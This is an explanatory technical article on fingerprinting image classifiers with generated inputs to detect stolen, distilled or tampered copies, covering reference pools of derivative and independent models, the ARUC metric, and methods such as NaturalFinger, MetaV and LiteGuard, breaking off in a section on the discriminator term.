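# Model fingerprinting with generated inputs

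## What a model fingerprint is and which models it must tell apart

Model fingerprinting uses a machine-learning model's answers to work out whether it was derived from another model. A fingerprint is a small set of inputs, often about a hundred images, each with an expected answer. Its maker sends the inputs to a model of unknown origin and counts how often the model gives the expected answer. Early schemes used photographs with small changes to their pixels, or plain noise. Since 2022, several research groups have made the inputs with generative models, networks that produce new images.

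In the usual setting, a company trains an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and sells access to it over the internet. A rival then opens a similar service, and the company suspects that it runs a copy of its classifier. The company can't inspect the rival's servers, but like any customer it can send pictures and read the labels that come back. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) described the problem this way, and later papers have mostly kept the assumption that the owner knows everything about its own classifier but gets only a single label from each query to the other one. Some services return more than a single label, and a test that needs only labels works on those too. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) lists grades of access that range from one label, through the top few labels and the probability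 of each, up to the model's raw scores.

Cao and colleagues claim only that a positive result makes theft likely and gives the owner a reason to collect other evidence and perhaps go to court.

### Which models count as copies

The classifier that the owner wants to defend is the protected model, and the one behind the rival's service is the suspect model. A derivative is any model made by copying, modifying or extracting the protected model. An independent model does the same task, but its makers trained it without using the protected model. Papers also call derivatives "positive" or "pirated" models, and independent models "negative". The owner has to decide whether the suspect is a derivative or an independent model.

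Whether a model is a derivative depends on its history, but the owner can observe only its behaviour. Behaviour on ordinary pictures reveals little about that history, because competent classifiers behave alike. Cao and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design as their protected model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. All of them, like the protected model, labelled 91 or 92 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Two classifiers that are each right 91 per cent of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 82 per cent of the pictures. The useful differences are in the mistakes and the doubtful cases. Training involves chance, so two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure still divide the space of inputs differently, as Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *FBI*.

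A thief has good reason to alter a copied model before using it. Fine-tuning trains the copy a little further, either in the last layer only or throughout the network. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, mostly to make the model smaller, and fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. Adversarial training adds deliberately misleading pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. Thieves can also combine changes. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) includes copies fine-tuned after pruning or after adding noise to the weights. A copy with unchanged weights can also give different answers if the service compresses or blurs each picture before classifying it, and Maho and colleagues count any such service as a variant.

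The copy has to stay useful, though, which limits how much a thief can alter it. Maho and colleagues set the limit at a relative accuracy loss of 15 per cent, so a copy of a classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time must stay above about 64 per cent. Cao and colleagues also argue that nobody has a motive to steal a model once stealing and disguising it takes more effort than training one from scratch.

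Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The new model reuses none of the original's weights and may have a different architecture. The technique is legitimate in itself, and according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. When an outsider trains a copy on the protected model's answers to queries, this is usually called model extraction. The queries can come from a different dataset; Yang and Lai (2023), in *NaturalFinger*, extracted copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier by sending it pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Distilled copies are hard to detect. When Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared seven fingerprinting methods in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, distillation weakened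 every method more than any other modification did.

Extraction through queries also happens outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. These cases establish the threat, but they involve language models, and most work on fingerprints with generated inputs deals with image classifiers. They therefore provide little evidence about whether such a fingerprint would have detected the extraction.

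### Fingerprints and watermarks

An owner who plans ahead can instead watermark the model during training, for instance by teaching it odd labels for a secret set of trigger pictures, and later check whether a suspect model gives those labels. A fingerprint relies on quirks that the finished model already has. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes watermarking as invasive and fingerprinting as non-invasive. Watermarking can reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues cite a watermark of only 20 pictures that lowered a classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, the redesign of a well-known network had raised accuracy on ImageNet by one point. Fingerprinting doesn't reduce accuracy, and it works for a model already in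 service that nobody can retrain.

An owner who uses a fingerprint instead of a watermark gives up a calculable error rate. With a watermark, the owner can choose the trigger labels at random and calculate how unlikely an unrelated model is to produce them. Nobody can do that calculation for a natural quirk, because the answer depends on all the models that other people might train. Maho and colleagues reject the claim that fingerprinting could replace watermarking, because no fingerprint, including their own, gives a formal guarantee about the model behind the interface. Godinot and colleagues conclude that, without a theoretical limit on false alarms, confidence in a fingerprint depends entirely on the quality of the experiments.

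Authors do not all distinguish fingerprinting from watermarking in the same way. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) classifies as watermarking most of the works that another survey had called fingerprinting. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) treats fingerprints that detect tampering as a kind of "fragile" watermark.

### Two tests that need opposite behaviour

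The word "fingerprint" covers two tests, and the one described so far is the ownership test. It uses inputs called fingerprint samples. The protected model and all its derivatives should give the same answer to each sample, and independent models should give a different one. A suspect model's matching rate is the share of samples on which it gives the expected answer. If this rate reaches a threshold, the owner counts the suspect as a derivative.

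In a tamper test, the owner has given the model to a cloud company that runs it for paying users, and wants to know whether the company still runs it unaltered. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) give several reasons why it might not. An intruder may have planted a trojan, a hidden rule that makes the model fail only when a certain pattern appears in the picture. Or the company may have swapped in a compressed version to save money. The paper cites a network that compression made 49 times smaller with an accuracy loss of 0.33 per cent, which ordinary users would hardly notice. A checksum of the model file does not help, because a dishonest host can send the checksum of the original. So the owner again sends inputs and compares answers, but now looks for inputs whose labels flip at the slightest change to the model. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measure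 this sensitivity as the probability that a randomly drawn modification to the model changes the label. They also found that a host who knows the method can pick out such inputs almost without error.

| Model that answers | Ownership test: same answers as the protected model? | Tamper test: same answers as the protected model? |
|---|---|---|
| The protected model, unaltered | Yes, on every sample | Yes, on every sample |
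| An altered derivative | Yes, on most samples | No, on at least one sample |
| An independent model | No, on most samples | No, on at least one sample |

The two tests conflict in the middle row, because a fine-tuned copy must agree with the original in one and disagree in the other. A sample that suits one test well is therefore a poor choice for the other. The decision rules also differ. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) calls a model modified if a single label differs, whereas an ownership test tolerates mismatches as long as the matching rate stays at or above the threshold. Maho and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of fingerprint as "fragile" and "robust".

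Tamper tests and ownership tests are easy to confuse. Godinot and colleagues formally define copy detection as a test that, with probability above 2/3, returns 1 if two models are equal and 0 if they are not. Taken literally, this is a tamper test, since a fine-tuned copy is not equal to its original. It becomes an ownership test only because they also require slightly modified versions to count as copies.

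### From decision boundaries to generated images

Where the useful inputs lie depends on how a classifier arrives at a label. It first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and then converts the logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(Z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} \exp(Z_j)}$$

Logits of 2 for frog, 1 for bird and 0 for horse give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is frog. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Crossing the boundary between frog and bird changes the label from one to the other.

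Modifying a model typically shifts its decision boundary slightly, while training a new model from scratch produces a different one. Nearly every competent model gives the same label to a picture far from any boundary, so such a picture doesn't help the owner identify a copy. A picture right at the boundary may change label after a trivial change to the model, so it is useful for detecting tampering. An ownership test needs pictures between these two extremes, and IPGuard searches for them by adjusting pixels directly.

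Generating fingerprint inputs is similar to making adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Given a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for the nearest picture $\hat{x}$ with $f(\hat{x}) \neq y$. Because the change exploits the decision boundary of one model, independent models will often still give the right label. The ideal input for an ownership test is a "conferrable" example, which misleads the protected model and its derivatives but no other models.

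Researchers turned to generated pictures because perturbed and noisy ones have two weaknesses. The first is that a rival can recognise such queries and refuse to answer them. Yang and Lai trained a small network on generic noise and generic adversarial examples, and it flagged 85 per cent of IPGuard's samples but only 0.3 per cent of their own generated pictures. The second is that adversarial training can remove the wrong answers the owner expects, because it trains a copy to label misleading pictures correctly. In the same experiments, it reduced the matching rate of derivatives on IPGuard's samples to zero. Maho and colleagues also get good results with unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, but a generator can produce new pictures on demand, while a photograph collection is finite.

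A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Both improve until the generated images look plausible. To make a fingerprint, the owner can keep the trained generator fixed and search for latent vectors whose images have the desired effect on the classifiers. The discriminator can check that the images still look real. Wang and colleagues use an autoencoder, a related kind of network that can also turn an existing image into a latent vector. For handwritten digits, a vector of 20 numbers is enough, and ideally each number controls one visible attribute.

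Yang and Lai search for "decision difference areas", regions of inputs that derivative models and independent models label differently. One of their samples is an image of a greenish bird, which one group labels as a bird and the other as a frog.

### How to score a fingerprint

The owner can evaluate a fingerprint on models whose origin it knows. Robustness is the share of derivatives that the test correctly identifies as derivatives, and uniqueness is the share of independent models that it correctly identifies as independent. Raising the test's threshold can lower robustness and raise uniqueness, but not the reverse.

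Two summary figures avoid the choice of a threshold. AUC is the probability that a random derivative has a higher matching rate than a random independent model, with ties counting half. Cao and colleagues found this insufficient and introduced ARUC, the area under the lower of the two curves as the threshold $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. With $R$ for robustness and $U$ for uniqueness,

$$\mathrm{ARUC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R(\tau),\, U(\tau)\}\, d\tau$$

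A small example shows how much the two can differ. Three derivatives have matching rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three independent models have rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A model counts as a copy if its matching rate is at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Robustness | Uniqueness | Lower of the two | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.033 |
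| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every derivative scores above every independent model, and any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 separates the two groups, so AUC is 1. But the areas add up to an ARUC of only about 0.47. ARUC would be 1 only if every derivative matched on all samples and every independent model matched on none.

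The low ARUC is a fair warning, because an owner can test only a sample of the world's models, and the next independent model might well match at 0.62. AUC doesn't measure how narrow the safe range is, which is why Cao and colleagues introduced ARUC. But ARUC doesn't quite measure the safe range either. When a fingerprint separates the groups perfectly, at every threshold one of the two curves is at 1, so the area equals the average matching rate of the derivatives minus that of the independent models, here 0.733 − 0.267. If all three derivatives had matched at 0.73 and all three independent models at 0.27, ARUC would have been almost the same, but the safe range would have been more than four times as wide. The individual matching rates are therefore useful alongside either measure. An ARUC in one paper also can't be compared directly with an AUC in another. Yang and Lai report an ARUC of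 0.91 for their method, which is a much stronger result than an AUC of 0.91 would be.

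## Building reference sets of copied and unrelated models

To find inputs that separate derivatives from independent models, an owner needs examples of both. The owner has neither, since thieves hold the derivatives and other companies hold the independent models. The owner therefore trains stand-ins of both kinds, called the reference pool, and looks for inputs that separate the two kinds. These inputs may not separate models outside the pool.

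The alternative is to use only the protected model, as IPGuard does when it places samples near that model's decision boundary. This seems to fail against extraction. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt IPGuard and tested it on copies trained from scratch on the protected model's labels. The copies gave the expected answer on 17.6 per cent of the samples, compared with 16.3 per cent for independent models. A copy inherits only some parts of the boundary, and we can't tell which parts by examining the protected model alone.

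### Conferrable examples

An independent model learns from true labels. An extracted copy learns from the protected model's labels, mistakes included, so it should also pick up some weaknesses that other models lack. An adversarial example "transfers" when it misleads a model other than the one it was made for. Lukas and colleagues call an example conferrable if it transfers to derivatives only. For a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, an input $x$ and a wrong label $t$, they define

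$$\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x; t) = \Pr_{M \in \mathcal{M}}[M(x) = t],$$

which is the share of the models that answer $t$. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the derivatives and $\mathcal{R}$ for the independent models, the score is

$$\mathrm{Confer}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{R}, x; t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\bigr).$$

It is 1 if all derivatives and no independent models answer $t$, and 0 if every model does or no derivative does.

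For CIFAR-10 they trained 18 derivatives and 18 independent models, all ResNet20, a small architecture. The search starts from an ordinary picture and adjusts its pixels step by step, within a fixed limit, to raise a smooth version of the score. Two further terms push the protected model away from its original answer and keep the derivatives' answers close to the protected model's. The protected model's label for the finished picture becomes the expected answer. They kept only pictures that scored at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, sorting even one model incorrectly lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so every picture they kept must have sorted all 36 correctly.

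At the tightest pixel limit, the samples' mean score fell from nearly perfect on the pool to 0.49 on models outside it. Unseen derivatives matched on 85 per cent of samples and unseen independent models on 42 per cent. A looser limit raised these rates to 98 and 75 per cent, narrowing the gap between the two groups. Lukas and colleagues take the drop from pool to unseen models as a sign that a larger pool would help.

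Their method reached an AUC of 1.0 on unseen retrained models, against 0.63 for IPGuard. Every copy ranked above every independent model, but the average gap between the groups was only about 30 percentage points. This is partly because many samples swap classes that look alike, and a model that misclassifies a cat will usually label it a dog, whatever the model's origin. Independent models trained on the same images also tend to share weaknesses, and those trained on CINIC, a similar dataset, matched much less often.

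Lukas and colleagues report three ways to remove the fingerprint. A thief who uses adversarial training from the start of the extraction lowers the matching rate to 15 per cent, and the copy is as accurate as the original (89.8 against 89.3 per cent). Starting from a network already trained on other photographs also works, if the thief has CIFAR-10 pictures to continue the training. The third way is to have true labels for well over half of the training data, although a thief with that many labels has less need to steal the model. They suggest using adversarial training when generating the samples, but didn't test this.

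### Training the two groups

The first step is to split the training data. *GanFinger* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2023) trains the protected model and the independent models on one part, with true labels. It trains the protected model's derivatives on the other part, with labels from the protected model. Yang and Lai instead use one half for the protected model and its derivatives and the other half for the independent models.

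Under Yang and Lai's split, most derivatives share training pictures with the protected model and the independent models don't, so a sample might separate the groups by their training data rather than their descent. Separating them by data would give the wrong answer under Ren and colleagues' split, where the independent models are the ones that share the protected model's pictures. The CINIC result suggests that this effect of shared data is real. Yang and Lai's split is reasonable for an owner with secret training data, since no honest rival could have used it. An owner who trained on a public dataset needs independent models trained on the same dataset.

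To make derivatives, the owner does to the protected model what a thief might do. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaV*, give the most detailed recipe:

- fine-tune the last layer or all layers, with or without first resetting the last layer to random values;
- prune between 10 and 90 per cent of the weights, or between 1/16 and 15/16 of the filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network);
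- distil the model into several other architectures.

They repeat the fine-tuning and distillation with different random seeds. For independent models, they recommend using smaller networks that the owner trains on its own data, public models fine-tuned on related data, and public models for unrelated tasks.

Models from the third source are easy to tell apart from a copy, so they probably do little to improve the fingerprint. Any pool the owner builds only approximates two infinite sets of models. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang and colleagues concede that this approximation introduces an error nobody can calculate, although their method gave stable results when they varied the pool's size and diversity.

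Varying the architectures may matter less than expected. Lukas and colleagues used a pool of only ResNet20 models, and the resulting samples could still be used to identify copies with quite different designs. In a second experiment, on 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, they used varied architectures, with 14 derivatives and 15 independent models. Copies matched on 76 to 100 per cent of samples and independent models on 34 to 61 per cent. But the pixel limit and the dataset also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mixed pool.

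Yang and Lai's NaturalFinger uses only eight derivatives and eight independent models from five architectures. Some are distilled and others are trained from scratch. Yang and Lai transform each generated image before the models classify it, which makes it harder for the search to exploit peculiarities of so few models.

### Mirror negatives

A pruned copy differs from a freshly trained independent model in both its ancestry and its pruning, so a test that compares only these two could be detecting either difference. Yang and Lai therefore built "mirror negative models" by taking an independent model with the protected model's architecture, ResNet18, and giving it every treatment that the protected model received. This produced 63 pairs: one untouched pair, 4 fine-tuned, 9 pruned, 9 with noise added to the weights, 10 adversarially trained, and 30 extracted by two methods. The mirror models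 are part of FingerBench, the collection of models they used to test their method.

For each pair, they report the matching rate of the derivative minus that of its mirror. If a treatment alone pushes any model towards the expected answers, both rates rise and the difference reveals this effect. Something like this happened with adversarial training, where derivatives slowly matched less on NaturalFinger's samples and mirrors slowly matched more as the share of misleading pictures grew. A comparison with untreated independent models would have missed the rise in the mirrors' matching rate. Under extraction, the difference stayed above 70 percentage points for all 15 architectures, ten of which were not in the pool.

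Mirrors don't control for training data, though, because each one learned from the other half of the pictures. Ancestry and data therefore still vary together. A stricter mirror would start from a model trained on the same half as the protected model, but with a different random seed.

### Two ways to learn from a pool

MetaV trains 100 inputs, each an adjustable array of numbers, together with a small network called the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier takes a model's outputs on all 100 inputs and returns the probability that the model is a derivative. Each of the 1,000 training steps draws one derivative and one independent model, adds the protected model, and adjusts both the inputs and the meta-verifier to make these probabilities more accurate. The method doesn't depend on class labels, so Pan and colleagues could also fingerprint a model that predicts drug doses and one that generates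 pictures of clothes. However, the meta-verifier is designed for full outputs, and a service may return only a label.

The MetaV evaluation used 140 models for each task, with a random half for training. On a classifier of skin lesions, MetaV reached an ARUC of 0.86 on the other half, compared with about 0.27 for IPGuard. The random split makes this result look somewhat better than it should. A copy with 40 per cent of its weights pruned may be in the training half and one with 50 per cent in the test half, so the test contains few models that differ much from those used in training.

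Yang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *MetaFinger*, keep the simple count of matching labels and use the pool only to shape the images. At each step they pick one derivative $p_a$ as an anchor, together with $k$ other derivatives $p_i$ and $k$ independent models $n_i$, and change the images $X$ to reduce

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_a(X), p_i(X)\bigr) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_a(X), n_i(X)\bigr).$$

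The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The derivative models must agree with one another. Each independent model must disagree with them but can do so in its own way, which makes the search easier.

MetaFinger also enlarges the pool without training every network from scratch, by adding random noise to a trained network's weights and fine-tuning it until its accuracy recovers. With six independent networks and five noisy variants of each, the match rate on the samples was 93 percentage points higher for derivatives than for independent models. Fifteen independent networks without variants produced a smaller gap. The variants therefore reduce the number of networks that must be trained from scratch, but each is still closely related to the network it came from. Yang and colleagues also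 assumed that a thief copies the weights, so their experiments don't cover extraction.

### What a larger pool buys and what it costs

GanFinger, which trains a generator to add small perturbations to photographs, gives the clearest figures on pool size.

| Networks in each pool | ARUC |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.726 |
| 15 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 0.847 |

The gain from adding five networks shrinks from 0.09 to 0.06, but the curve hasn't flattened at 20 networks. These results come from a single protected model on CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence of how many networks a larger task would need.

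Ren and colleagues present GanFinger as a fast method, which made its samples in 49 seconds, against 163 for IPGuard, 322 for MetaFinger and 56,668 (nearly 16 hours) for conferrable examples. Pan and colleagues had measured just over 2,860 seconds for conferrable examples, so that last figure depends heavily on the set-up. More importantly, the times exclude training the pool. Ren and colleagues justify this by saying that the methods share that step, but IPGuard doesn't, because it needs only the protected model.

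The omitted training time is by far the larger part. Pan and colleagues estimate that training just over 100 models on ImageNet would take more than 50 days on mid-range hardware, or about half a day each. GanFinger used 40 networks to train its generator and another 20 to validate the samples. At that rate, training all 60 would take about a month, while generating the fingerprint would take 49 seconds, or perhaps a few minutes.

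### Getting by with fewer trained models

LiteGuard, published in March 2026, reduces the computation needed to build both pools. Yang and colleagues add checkpoints, the snapshots that training software routinely saves as a network learns, which takes almost no extra computation. Very early checkpoints answer nearly at random and very late ones duplicate the finished model, so they use checkpoints from the middle of training onwards. For CIFAR-100, they used every twentieth epoch (pass through the training data) from the 400th to the 600th. The protected model's checkpoints are earlier versions of it rather than copies derived from it, so the method relies on their differing from it in roughly the way a modified copy would.

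The other change aims to reduce overfitting, where the inputs separate the models in the pool but no others. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the number of values that MetaV adjusts together, which by their formula is about 1.3 million for 100 CIFAR-100 inputs and a verifier of MetaV's size. LiteGuard gives each input its own verifier, a single weighted sum, and trains each input and its verifier separately from the others, adjusting about 3,200 values at a time.

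They tested the idea with the smallest possible pool, which held the protected model and one independent model, plus checkpoints. On 91 derivatives and 100 independent models that were not used to build the fingerprint, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.936 and MetaV 0.676. Each change helped by a similar amount. MetaV rose to 0.793 with the small verifiers, and LiteGuard fell to 0.809 with MetaV's large one. When groups of 50 inputs shared a verifier, AUC dropped to 0.853. Deeper verifiers also reduced performance on a task of predicting molecular properties. On that task, LiteGuard with two trained models per pool slightly outperformed MetaV with ten, and LiteGuard with five nearly equalled MetaV with 30.

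LiteGuard remains weakest on distilled copies. Its AUC for them was 0.786 on CIFAR-100, below the 0.816 of ADV-TRA, a method that follows paths of adversarial examples across the decision boundary. On a protein property prediction task it was 0.534, barely better than chance. The pool contained no distilled models in either case, which may partly explain the low scores, since a checkpoint of the original model is a poor substitute for a distilled one.

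*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the newest method. It still trains independent models, but replaces modified copies with the protected model's own inner layers. At every step it draws a random subset of the independent models, so that the search can't fit the quirks of a fixed group.

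## Optimising a generator's input so that copies and unrelated models disagree

Once the owner has a reference pool, a generator can supply the candidate inputs. NaturalFinger, which Yang and Lai published in May 2023, keeps a trained GAN fixed and adjusts only the latent vector. The search succeeds if it finds an image that the derivatives in the pool label one way and the independent models label another.

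Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) used a forerunner of this method to attack classifiers. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, they searched a GAN's latent vectors for pictures that a single classifier mislabels. Some classifiers are mathematically guaranteed to resist small pixel changes, but the guarantee doesn't cover newly generated pictures. About 87 per cent of the generated pictures succeeded against one such classifier of handwritten digits, and about 89 per cent against another. Five people labelled each picture, and it counted as a success only if the majority saw the intended digit.

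An owner can skip that check because an ownership test doesn't depend on an image's true class. It only needs images on which copies and unrelated models disagree. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 partly because people find its images harder to label than digits, but Yang and Lai use it. Besides the greenish bird, their samples include images on which the two groups split between horse and deer, aeroplane and ship, or bird and aeroplane.

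### Choosing the starting pictures

Yang and Lai start with random latent vectors. The generator turns each vector into a picture, which they keep only if every derivative in the pool classifies it correctly. They treat this as a sign of quality, which matters because poor pictures make the later optimisation harder and are easier for a thief to notice.

Nobody has labelled the generated pictures, so it is unclear what classifying one "correctly" means. Some GANs, including the one that Yang and Lai mainly use, generate a picture of a requested class, and that class could serve as the right answer. But Yang and Lai also ran their method with WGAN-GP, an older GAN that normally takes no class, so a picture probably counts as correctly classified when all derivatives give it the same label. That label becomes the picture's original label.

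Agreement among classifiers is weak evidence that a picture looks real, because a classifier can label a generated picture correctly even if it looks unrealistic to a person. *AT-GAN* (2019) raises this objection to Song and colleagues' method, which also relies on a classifier to keep its pictures in the right class. The filter is still useful because it supplies pictures on which the derivatives already agree, so the search only has to change the independent models' answers while preserving the derivatives' answers.

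### Choosing the other label

The derivatives keep the original label as their target. The independent models need a different one, and the simplest choice would be a random wrong label. Yang and Lai instead use a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, to find a label that lies close by. For each pixel, the attack computes whether a higher or a lower value would increase the classifier's error on the original label $y$. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

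$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x, y)\bigr)$$

The attack is untargeted, meaning it pushes the picture away from $y$ without aiming at any particular class. The independent models then label the altered pictures, and the most common label becomes the target for those models. The owner discards the altered pictures and keeps only this label, which Yang and Lai call the adversarial label.

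A small step away from "bird" usually crosses the nearest boundary in that direction, so the new label belongs to a neighbouring region. With ten classes, a wrong label chosen at random would be the nearest one only one time in nine. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how far they had to change CIFAR-10 pictures to reach a chosen wrong label, and their figures show how much the choice of wrong label matters. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and distance was the square root of the summed squared changes.

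| Target label | Average change needed | Success of the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong label | 0.17 | 99% |
| Random wrong label | 0.33 | 51% |
| Hardest wrong label | 0.51 | 1% |

The average in the first row is a little low because the classifier was only 80 per cent accurate, so about a fifth of the pictures already had a wrong label and needed no change. Without those pictures the average would be about 0.21, still well below 0.33. These distances are measured in pixels, and a generator may not be able to produce the smallest pixel change, but a label that is close in pixels is probably also easier to reach by changing the latent vector.

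The published pseudocode doesn't cover the case in which the attack fails. If the step is too small, most independent models still label the picture "bird", and both groups get the same target. The search would then push all the models towards agreement. The resulting picture would pass Yang and Lai's final screening, which only checks that every model in the pool gives its assigned label. An implementation should therefore drop a picture as soon as both groups get the same target.

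An ownership test only requires independent models to output some label other than "bird", so a single target for all of them is also stricter than necessary. Unlike MetaFinger, NaturalFinger pushes them all towards "frog", even a model for which "aeroplane" would be nearer. Yang and Lai didn't compare the two rules, so their results don't show whether the common target helps or merely does little harm.

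### The loss function

The search minimises a single number, the loss, which is low when every model in the pool gives its target label and the picture looks natural. With $m$ derivatives $p_i$, $n$ independent models $n_i$ and a picture $X$, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CW}\bigl(p_i(X), y_{\text{orig}}\bigr) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CW}\bigl(n_i(X), y_{\text{adv}}\bigr) + \lambda L_d.$$

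The first sum concerns the derivatives, the second the independent models, and $L_d$ comes from the GAN's discriminator, with the weight $\lambda$. CW stands for the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the logits $Z$ of one model with a target label $t$:

$$\mathrm{CW}(Z, t) = \max\bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -k\bigr)$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is zero at the decision boundary and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below $-k$, so a model no longer affects the search once the target leads by $k$. The search then depends only on models that still give the wrong label or where the target leads by less than $k$.

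The choice of $k$ therefore sets the minimum lead that each model's score for its assigned label must have over its scores for other labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that $k = 0$ produces examples that a slight further change can undo. Carlini and Wagner used $k = 0$ in their main attacks because they wanted the smallest possible change to a picture. An owner who expects thieves to modify the model wants a larger $k$, so that the labels can survive those modifications. Yang and Lai don't give their value of $k$, which makes the method harder to reproduce.

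A given $k$ is also stricter for some models than for others, because networks differ in the scale of their logits. In one of Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one trained with defensive distillation. A lead of 0.5 would be substantial in the first network but negligible in the second. A model with very large logits could also dominate the average in the loss. The pool in NaturalFinger probably contains no model this extreme, but it does mix five architectures, whose logit scales may differ.

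Logits suit this search better than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that as an ordinary picture is changed into a misleading one, the target's logit changes almost linearly, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve. The probability starts close to zero and nearly flat, so it gives the search little indication of which direction to take. On handwritten digits, three of the probability-based losses they tried succeeded for between 44 and 74 per cent of random targets, depending on how they kept the pixel values within range, while the logit difference succeeded every time. NaturalFinger starts from pictures that the derivatives all classify alike and that most independent models probably classify the same way, so it faces much the same difficulty.

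### One step in numbers

Suppose the pool contains one derivative and one independent model, and the current picture shows a greenish bird. The derivative should answer "bird" and the independent model "frog". Yang and Lai's text gives these answers for their greenish bird, but the picture's caption swaps them. The logits below are invented.

| Model | Bird | Frog | Aeroplane | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
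| Derivative | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | Bird | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 |
| Independent model | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | Frog | 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 |
| Same independent model | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | Aeroplane | 1.8 − 0.0 = 1.8 |

The derivative model already gives its target label, with a lead of 0.5. With $k = 1$, as here, its loss is −0.5. The loss would be the same for any $k$ of at least 0.5, but with $k = 0$ it would be 0, and the derivative model would have no influence on the step.

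The independent model still classifies the picture as "bird". The search has to close a gap of 0.6 to change that to "frog". If a random draw had picked "aeroplane" as the target, the gap would be 1.8, and the picture would have to lose much of what makes it look like an animal.

With "frog" as the target, the two losses add up to 0.1, leaving the discriminator aside. The computer now works out how this sum changes with each number in the latent vector. Say one of these numbers is 0.30, and the sum rises 0.4 times as fast as that number does. With Yang and Lai's learning rate of 0.5, the new value is

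$$0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.10.$$

The other numbers in the vector change at the same time by the same rule, and the generator produces a new picture, perhaps of a slightly greener bird. Suppose the derivative's logits are now 1.9, 1.5 and 0.1, and the independent model's are 1.6, 1.4 and 0.0. Their losses are −0.4 and 0.2, so the sum has fallen from 0.1 to −0.2. Both models still classify the picture as "bird", but the independent model is now close to switching to another class.

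The derivative's lead shrank from 0.5 to 0.4 in the process. Both models receive the same picture, and a change that makes one more likely to classify it as a frog tends to have the same effect on the other. The search can succeed only if, over many steps, it finds features of the picture that affect the independent model more than the derivative. With eight models of each kind, those features have to work for all sixteen.

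### The discriminator term and its sign

If the search uses only the two classifier terms, it can find latent vectors whose pictures no longer look natural. Yang and Lai counter this by also using the discriminator's score for each new picture. The discriminator is already trained, so the search needs no real photographs.

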